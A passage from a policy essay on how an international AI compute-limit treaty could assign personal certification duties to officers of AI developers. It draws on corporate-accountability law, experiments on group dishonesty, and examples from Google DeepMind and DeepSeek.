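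The government can act as Holmstrom's principal by charging each signer the full $2 million. One signer will then make the check, which lowers the chance of an omission to 2%. A second check of the same quality would save the next signer only $32,000 in expected fines, so that signer still has no reason to make it. Heavier fines would help. It would also help to assign each signer a different check, such as one on the chip logs and one on the models' histories, and require them to certify that they personally made it, because anyone who signed without making the check would be knowingly lying.

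Prison terms already have the feature Holmstrom recommends, since two convicted signers each serve five years instead of splitting the term between them. But those terms apply only to knowing lies, and free-riding mostly leads to careless omissions.

The model assumes that people care only about money and effort. Experiments have tested whether being in a group also weakens people's scruples. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy mouse. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight with eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In the groups 58.6% took it, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time, and every group lost all its mice. (The mice were laboratory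 surplus that would otherwise have died anyway, which the participants learned afterward.)

People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were the most likely to take the money. The same effect appeared when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a children's cancer charity. In a version where people chose one after another, almost nobody gave to the charity after learning that someone before them had taken the money.

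This finding applies less to joint signers, because any one of them can stop the certificate by refusing to sign. In the experiment, one selfish choice was enough to do the harm, so no participant could prevent it alone. The finding applies better to an officer who expects the company to replace anyone who refuses. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, saying that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO". A signer who believes that has little reason to refuse, even with the formal power to block the certificate.

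In another experiment, giving each group member a veto did not keep groups honest. Kocher and colleagues had participants report a number, and they could earn money by misreporting it (Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2017). Of those acting alone, 61.5% lied. The figure was 89.7% in groups whose members all had to report the same number to get paid, so that any one of them could have blocked the lie, and 86.3% in groups without that requirement. According to Kocher, groups lie more when their members share a financial gain and have to coordinate to get it.

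Nobody in that experiment faced prison, and a number on a form is a smaller matter than a treaty. But the result makes it important which officers sign together. A chief executive and a compute chief whose bonuses both depend on the next model share a financial gain, while a chief executive and a compliance officer on a fixed salary do not. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants and found that people who could cheat together did so more when the financial incentives were high. The stakes at an AI developer are far higher than any laboratory experiment could offer.

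The evidence that a second person helps is mixed. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested whether two people deciding together offer fewer bribes than one person. Adding the second person made no difference in a one-time game but reduced bribes in a repeated one. Officers would sign certificates every year, so the result for repeated games is mildly encouraging.

### What the company knows and what its officers know

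When officers split the certification between them and none can be charged, a prosecutor might charge the company instead. American courts sometimes treat a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it.

The best-known case involved the Bank of New England. American banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it. A trial jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers charged with helping the bank break the law.

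In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. A federal appeals court rejected the objection in an opinion by Judge Bownes. The court reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that they should not be able to plead innocence because no one had combined the information.

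The crime had to be willful, so besides pooled knowledge the jury had to find either that one employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In the two-cluster example, a court following this decision could conclude that the developer knew both figures and therefore the total. Prosecutors would still have to show something like flagrant indifference, perhaps by proving that the developer had never set up a way to add up a model's compute across clusters.

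The decision supports that argument less than it appears to. There was evidence that individual employees had known enough on their own. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The judge's example was also about pooling knowledge of a legal requirement, while the AI case would require pooling facts about a model. In 1985 the same appeals court had held that another bank committed no crime by failing to report a customer's smaller purchases, because the bank did not know he was splitting them up to avoid a report.

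Pooling employees' knowledge also doesn't help prosecutors convict an officer. A company can act and learn only through its employees, so courts have a reason to attribute what they know to the company. Courts have no similar reason to attribute what the vice president knows to the compute chief. A conviction under the false statements law depends on what the accused person knew, and each of these two officers knew only one number, which was below the limit.

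Only the company could then be convicted, and a company can't be imprisoned. The maximum fine in the bank's case was $500,000 a count, or $15.5 million for all 31, and the actual fine was far lower. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15.5 million for computing capacity about every nine hours. An AI law could set a far higher fine, but shareholders would pay it, and the signature requirement was meant to put a person at risk.

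The Treasury's simpler remedy was to change its rules so that banks had to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day and report them as one if the total exceeded $10,000. An AI law can likewise make the addition an explicit duty and name who does it.

Another bank case suggests who that might be. A Department of Justice brief describes a customer who bought a $6,000 cashier's check at one branch, a $4,750 check at a second and two $1,000 money orders at a third. No branch handled more than $10,000, the customer told no employee about the total of $12,750, and the bank filed no report. Prosecutors charged the customer, who knew the total, and won a conviction. At an AI developer, the person in that position is the research lead who moved the model from one cluster to the other. The law in the two-cluster example required statements from the wrong people, because it divided the statement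 by cluster when the limit applies to models.

### How companies use sub-certification

Lynn (2022) points out in *One More Anniversary* that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the SEC's rules require anyone below the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification. Companies quickly introduced sub-certification themselves. In a survey of 555 corporate treasury and finance officials, more than two-thirds already had to certify information they provided (IAS Plus, *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information*, 2003).

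Sub-certification is now nearly universal among large American companies. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey of 102 companies from November and December 2025. Of these, 92% required at least one employee to sub-certify every quarter. Half had 11 to 30 people doing so, and a quarter had 51 or more. The respondents were members of a professional society for corporate governance, so companies that take sub-certification seriously are probably overrepresented.

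Even at these companies, the process often looks weak. Only 3% gave sub-certifiers regular mandatory training, and 44% had no formal way of introducing people to the task. Two-thirds sent everyone the same questionnaire, whatever their job. Many respondents told EY that sub-certification had never or only rarely uncovered a concern worth investigating, and about a third had no formal process for examining one. There may have been little to find, and one respondent said the forms prompt useful conversations and corrections to drafts even when nobody raises a formal concern. Still, a signer can take only limited reassurance from a process that almost never uncovers a concern.

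Sub-certification still gives the signer considerable legal protection. Lynn, a securities lawyer who had worked at the SEC, explains that it is harder to prove an executive knew a report was false if subordinates had said in writing that it was true. The more specific their statements are, the more they protect the signer. Lynn also notes the criticism that sub-certification lets top executives pass responsibility down to their employees.

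Under a treaty, the same specificity can also help inspectors hold a chief executive to account. A form that reads "my department complied" protects the chief executive but gives an inspector no useful information. Listing the compute of each model protects an honest chief executive just as well, but the form would be strong evidence against one who received figures of 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 for the same model and signed the certification anyway.

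Some evidence suggests that sub-certification can also make staff less willing to speak up. In *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) gave participants a scenario in which they knew a superior had committed fraud. In some versions the superior had signed a sub-certification that there was no fraud, and in others there was no sub-certification. The experiment also varied whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC.

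Participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, and said they were less likely to report it, when the superior had signed. The weaker sense of responsibility accounted for part of the drop. Apparently some participants felt that the signer was now responsible for the matter. The timing made no difference.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, and employees with a real boss might be more or less willing to report. The result is still a warning for AI developers, because an engineer who notices an unlisted run may be the only person outside the team who knows of it. If the head of that team has already signed an internal statement, the engineer might not report the run. The forms could state that a manager's signature doesn't relieve anyone else of the duty to report, and give the address of the national authority. Nobody seems to have tested whether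 such a statement would help.

### Britain's statements and maps

Since 2016, British banks have worked under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a law that directly addresses the problem of an important domain with nobody in charge. It followed the financial crisis, when regulators often struggled to show which executive had been responsible for a failure. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which describes what that person is in charge of. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how all the responsibilities and reporting lines fit together and should reveal any gap before something goes wrong.

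"Certification" in the regime's name refers to firms certifying each year that certain employees below the top level are fit to do their jobs, which is different from its meaning here. The Statement of Responsibilities sets out what a manager must look after, but doesn't certify that everything there is in order. Its purpose is to prevent managers from claiming that a failure was outside their job. When TSB's computer systems failed, the regulator could fine Carlos Abarca because technology was his documented responsibility.

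The regime's critics complain mainly about the paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 responses to a consultation that ran from July to October 2025. Large firms said the yearly fitness checks meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the resulting certificate a formality. Others objected to updating Statements of Responsibilities for trivial reasons, such as a temporary change in reporting lines. Some firms said the regime's emphasis on individual accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

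The British government agreed with much of this. It and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. The government plans to remove the yearly fitness certificates from the statute, repeal the detailed legal requirements for Statements of Responsibilities, and let the regulators write more flexible rules in their place. Parliament has to pass a law first, but the regime's two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, have already made some changes under their existing powers. Most of these changes took effect on April 24, 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). Chambers (2026) reports that firms now have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to their statements and maps.

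The reforms keep individual accountability, and few respondents wanted to abolish it. Some defended the statements as an important source of clarity, and some warned that having too few senior managers could create gaps, especially in complex or international groups. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says people widely believe the regime has made financial firms safer. But the regulator is assessing its own rules, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of the many other reforms that followed the crisis.

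An AI developer's map could be a short list of every cluster and every large model, with one named person responsible for each and one for the totals. The British timetable would be too slow, because in six months 100,000 chips could perform six times as many operations as the sample certificate allows for one model. A developer should have to add a new cluster to the map before training anything on it, but changes in reporting lines could wait for the yearly certificate.

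### A certificate from every department

Some American health care companies face a stricter requirement than Britain's, because their managers must certify that their departments obeyed the rules. The requirement appears in the corporate integrity agreements that companies accept when they settle fraud claims. These agreements also require directors to sign board resolutions. A recent example is HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026), between the health department's inspector general and the company Modern Nuclear.

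The agreement names the company's president and chief executive as certifiers and lets the inspector general add others. Once a year, each certifies that they have been trained in the rules, that their job includes ensuring their department's compliance, and that to the best of their knowledge the department complies. They must base this on sources within their own area, such as the department's figures and conversations with its staff. They also acknowledge that the United States will rely on the statement. A certifier who knows of a problem lists it as an exception below the certification, and one who can't certify at all must explain why.

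So far this is a split signature, with the same weakness as the two-cluster example. The agreement addresses that weakness by also having the compliance officer and the chief executive each certify that the whole company meets the agreement's requirements, apart from anything described in the annual report. They also certify that they have reviewed the report, made reasonable inquiries about it and believe it is accurate.

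In 2012, an agreement required the medical device maker Orthofix to find enough certifiers to cover every relevant "business unit, department or functional area", according to JD Supra. Under such a rule, a company can't leave out a department by giving it no certifier. The agreement with the testing company Progenity, excerpted in Law Insider's *Common use of Management Certifications Clause in Contracts*, required the company to write down what certifiers had to do before signing, including which reports to read and which sub-certifications to collect.

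The penalties fall on the company. Modern Nuclear would owe up to $50,000 for each false certification. A false certification also counts as a material breach, for which the inspector general can bar the company from federal health programs for up to five years. That could put a company that depends on Medicare patients out of business. A national authority could make a comparable threat to suspend a developer's permission to do large training runs. Managers who knowingly lied would still be liable under the false statements law.

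These agreements are useful mainly because they provide tested wording and show that a government can require certificates for individual departments and for the whole company at the same time. They don't show that departmental certificates reduce fraud, because the companies that sign them have all just settled a case and are subject to many other new checks.

### Adding up by cluster and by model

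A developer could combine the two layers in one table of its computing work. The figures below are in units of 10^25 operations and use the model from the two-cluster example.

| | Own cluster | Rented cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Model B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Small experiments and service to customers | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 29 |

The officer responsible for each cluster uses the chip logs to certify that cluster's column total. The research lead for each model uses the model's history to certify its row total. The official signer certifies that the rows and columns add up to the same grand total and that no cluster is missing. Anyone reading the table would see at once that Model A's total of 12 exceeds the limit of 10.

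The two sets of figures check each other because they come from people with different records. If the research lead left out the work on the rented cluster, the rows would add up to 24 while the columns still added up to 29, and someone would have to explain the difference. The lead could hide the omission only by persuading another team to claim the missing operations or the vice president to report too few. The totals would never match exactly, because estimates of utilization vary, so the authority would have to set a tolerance. A tolerance of 5% of the grand total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations here, enough to hide a run that belongs on the sample certificate's list. A tolerance in chip-hours could be much tighter, because staff can count those directly.

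A borrowed cluster won't show up in the arithmetic if it appears in neither the rows nor the columns. To cover that case, the official signer would have to describe how the company searched for undeclared chips and name the person who did the search.

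## Naming the signer by title or by function

A law has to identify the officer who certifies a developer's totals, but job titles differ between companies and change often, and some companies lack a given post. A law that copied Sarbanes-Oxley would require the chief financial officer to sign. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was only planning to hire its first chief financial officer in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). Developers also combine jobs differently. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) lists Yan Junjie as both chairman and chief executive of the Chinese developer MiniMax, while its rival StepFun has a different person in each post.

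A law can name the signer by title, as SB 1047 did with the chief technology officer. It can also name the signer by function, describing what the person does or has the power to do, such as stop any training run. A third method is designation, in which the company names a person and the authority records the name. These methods can be combined, as they are for the accountable managers of European airlines.

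A title is easy to check, but a company can give it to someone with little power. A description of a function is harder to evade, but several people may fit it, and after a violation each can say that someone else was the required signer. Having the company designate a signer makes clear who is responsible for signing, but the company can pick someone who knows nothing about its compliance.

### Three existing rules

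Companies that discharge pollutants into American waters need a permit, and eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports* requires a "responsible corporate officer" to sign the application. The same phrase appears in the doctrine under which John Park was convicted, but here it only determines who signs. The phrase covers a president, secretary, treasurer, or vice president in charge of a principal business function, and anyone else who makes similar decisions for the company.

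A site manager can also qualify if the company has authorized the manager to sign. The manager must have the authority to make the decisions that govern the site, including recommending major investments, and be able to ensure that staff gather complete and accurate information. This is a better test than headcount, which is a poor guide to who matters at an AI developer. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, a site manager can qualify partly because the site employs more than 250 people, but DeepSeek had 139 research and development staff in early 2025.

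For routine reports, the officer can delegate the signature in writing to a named person or to whoever holds a named position, such as plant manager. The regulator gets a copy of the delegation.

The Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide from American power plants, relies on a designated representative. A plant may have several owners and a separate operator, but eCFR's *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative* (1993) requires it to have "one and only one" representative, whose statements and failures to act bind every owner and operator, whatever they have agreed privately. The plant can't get a permit until the regulator has a complete form naming this person. eCFR's *CAIR Designated Representative for CAIR SO2 Sources* (2005), a later emissions-trading rule, uses the same design.

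The owners may also name an alternate, whose acts count as the representative's own. According to FindLaw, if the two take conflicting actions at the same time, the representative's action prevails. An AI authority shouldn't copy that rule. If a signer certified that a model was within the limit and the alternate reported that it wasn't, the authority ought to investigate.

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines the senior manager by function and leaves the company to name the person. When Ofcom, the regulator, sends an online service an information notice (a legal demand for information), it can require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. That person must have a significant role in managing or making decisions about the company's compliance, and be in a position to ensure that the company obeys the notice. The manager doesn't certify the reply, but can be liable if it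 is false and they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent that.

Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) adds that the company must name an individual, not a team. Ofcom decides case by case whether to ask for a name, and normally wants evidence that the manager has acknowledged being named. An AI law should require the same evidence, so that signers know their role before any prosecution. But it should define the function differently, because a compliance manager with no say over training could satisfy the British definition.

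| | US water permits | US Acid Rain Program | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Title or similar function | Designation | Function and designation |
| Minimum rank | Senior officer, or site manager with set powers | None | Significant role in compliance |
| Stand-in | Person or position authorized in writing, for reports | One named alternate, or two in a special case | None |
| When the person changes | New authorization by the next filing, if needed | New form at any time | Company names someone when a notice requires it |

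### A laboratory inside a larger group

Google DeepMind trains models, Google's infrastructure division runs the data centers, and both belong to Alphabet. Under a rule like the one for water permits, Alphabet could choose a vice president from either side. A vice president from Google DeepMind would know the models' histories, and one from infrastructure would know the clusters, but neither could vouch for everything in the sample certificate. The water rule avoids this problem because each permit covers discharges from a particular facility, whose manager can find out what they contain.

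The British approach depends on which company receives the notice. If the authority wrote to a subsidiary that employed the researchers, the subsidiary would have to name one of its own managers, who might have no power over chips belonging to another company in the group.

The acid rain rule deals with this best, if the law treats the whole group as one plant. Alphabet would list every company in the group that trains models or owns or rents chips, and one signer would bind them all. The list should extend beyond Google, because Alphabet also owns companies such as Waymo, which trains models for self-driving cars. Alphabet couldn't exempt a subsidiary by leaving it off the list, because under FindLaw's *Changing the designated representative*, the representative's statements bind even an owner or operator that the form omits.

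But the acid rain rule doesn't test whether the representative has real power. Under eCFR's *Certificate of representation*, the representative certifies that they have "all necessary authority" and were chosen under an agreement that binds the owners. The owners normally don't submit that agreement, and the regulator has no duty to judge whether it is adequate. An AI authority should read the equivalent agreement and check that engineers in Google's data centers would obey a signer who worked for Google DeepMind.

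A group may also operate in several countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Alphabet is based in California, so the British and American governments might both demand a certificate. If each accepted a different signer for the training on its own territory, nobody would vouch for the worldwide total for a model trained in both countries, as in the two-cluster example. The two governments should accept the same signer and the same worldwide total.

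### A compute chief who leaves in June

Suppose the chief compute officer is the signer and leaves on June 30, and the certificate for that year is due in January. The water rule lets a company delegate the signing of reports to a position, so the successor can sign without new paperwork, but the authority may not notice that the person has changed. The rule's certification is also written for someone who supervised the preparation of a document. In January, the successor could truthfully say they had supervised the report, although they had no part in the training it described for the first half of the year.

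Section 110 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives a named manager a defense if they became a senior manager too recently to have prevented the company from ignoring a notice, or if they weren't a senior manager when someone gave false information or destroyed records. This is fair to a successor who arrives in July and discovers that staff deleted the logs in April, but a law with this defense also has to require a statement from whoever was in charge in April.

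Under the acid rain rule, the old representative's submissions still bind the owners and the new representative, so a company can't disown a report by replacing the person who signed it. A change of representative takes effect when the regulator receives the new form. If the representative leaves suddenly, the alternate can act in the meantime.

A departing AI signer could certify everything up to their last day, as suggested earlier for compute chiefs, but splitting the year between two signers would again leave nobody to certify the total. If a model used 6 × 10^25 operations by June 30, when the first signer left, and 5 × 10^25 afterward, the total could exceed the limit even though neither part did. The departing signer should report a running total for each unfinished model, and the successor should certify the final total, including the inherited part.

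The successor should be able to check the inherited figure. They could have 30 days to compare it with the chip logs and report any disagreement to the authority. If the signer died or refused to cooperate, the alternate would file the handover statement.

### The legal representative of a Chinese developer

The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, already gives every company a legal representative. This is a director or manager who carries out the company's business, as determined by its articles of association. The representative's acts in the company's name bind it in civil matters, such as contracts, and it can't use internal limits on the representative's powers as a defense against an outsider who acted in good faith.

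The company's registered representative would be a convenient signer for a national authority because the name is in a public register. If the company changes its representative without updating the register, it can't rely on the change against someone who acted in good faith. An AI law would have to extend the representative's power to bind the company from civil matters to certificates, but it wouldn't need to create a new office.

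An officer who can bind the company may not know what it has trained. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile based on Chinese records, listed Pei Tian as DeepSeek's legal representative, executive director and general manager at the end of January 2025. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, held none of those posts, but all the researchers reported directly to him, and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* calls him the company's "actual controller". After a funding round in November 2026, he still held about 67% of DeepSeek and kept control, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

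A rule that named the legal representative would have selected Pei in early 2025. A rule that named the chief executive might have selected Pei too, because general manager is the nearest Chinese title. Only a rule based on control over training would clearly have selected Liang. Pei may have known a lot about the company's models, but the office of legal representative did not require it. For a published model such as DeepSeek-V3, Pei could have copied the figure of 2.788 million chip-hours from the technical report. But to certify that no other large run existed, Pei would have had to ask the researchers or Liang.

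China's 2023 rules on generative AI wouldn't fill this gap. They require some providers to file their algorithms with the government, but they apply to services for the public, not to training that stays inside a company.

One person can also control companies that have different legal representatives. High-Flyer, the hedge fund business from which DeepSeek grew, developed its own computing platform. Liang was also the controlling shareholder of High-Flyer's asset management company, but Exovera identified Xu Jin as the legal representative of High-Flyer's main companies. If DeepSeek trained part of a model on High-Flyer's chips, Pei could bind DeepSeek and Xu could bind High-Flyer, but neither could bind both. The law should therefore make companies under common control choose one signer, even when the controller is a person rather than a parent company.

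Some developers have a parent company abroad. WireScreen explains that most of the five Chinese developers it studied were set up with a holding company outside China, usually in the Cayman Islands, and an operating company in China that held the licenses and employed the staff. StepFun dropped this structure in April 2026, and only MiniMax was certain to keep it. If a law required the top company to sign, the signer might be a Cayman director who had never visited the data center and whom Chinese courts couldn't easily reach. The operating company should file the certification, with the parent's written consent, and name a signer the courts can reach.

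### A workable clause

A clause that dealt with all three cases could combine function and designation:

1. Companies under common control that train models or hold AI chips choose one signer by written agreement. The signer's statements bind all of them, including any that the form omits.
2. The signer runs the group or reports directly to the person who does.
3. The signer can read every training record in the group and stop any run. The form names everyone who can overrule the signer.
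4. One named alternate has the same access and powers, and both people sign the form to accept the role.
5. A departing signer certifies each model's running total within seven days. The successor certifies the full total.
6. None of the companies may start a run above 10^25 operations unless the authority has a current form.

The signer has to meet both the rank requirement and the requirement for power over runs. A minimum rank alone would have let DeepSeek name any of its researchers, since they all reported to Liang. If the only requirement were power over runs, a developer could name a scheduler administrator, who is too junior to defy an executive. If no one below Alphabet's chief executive had authority over both the researchers and the data centers, the company would have to give someone that authority or have the chief executive sign.

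The requirement to name anyone who can overrule the signer is meant to cover founders who hold no office. If DeepSeek had designated Pei as the signer, Liang's name would still have been on the form, and inspectors would have known to interview him too.

The deadline for filling a vacancy should be short. Chinese companies have 30 days to replace a legal representative who resigns, and in that time 100,000 chips could train a new model up to the sample certificate's limit. A developer with an alternate already on record could continue its current runs while it looked for a successor. If both posts were empty, it should have to pause any run above the threshold until it filled one of them.

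The authority should hold the form but need not publish the signer's name. Ofcom generally expects not to publish the names of senior managers when it takes action against their companies. But the developer's employees should know the name, because an engineer who discovers an unlisted run needs to know whom to tell.
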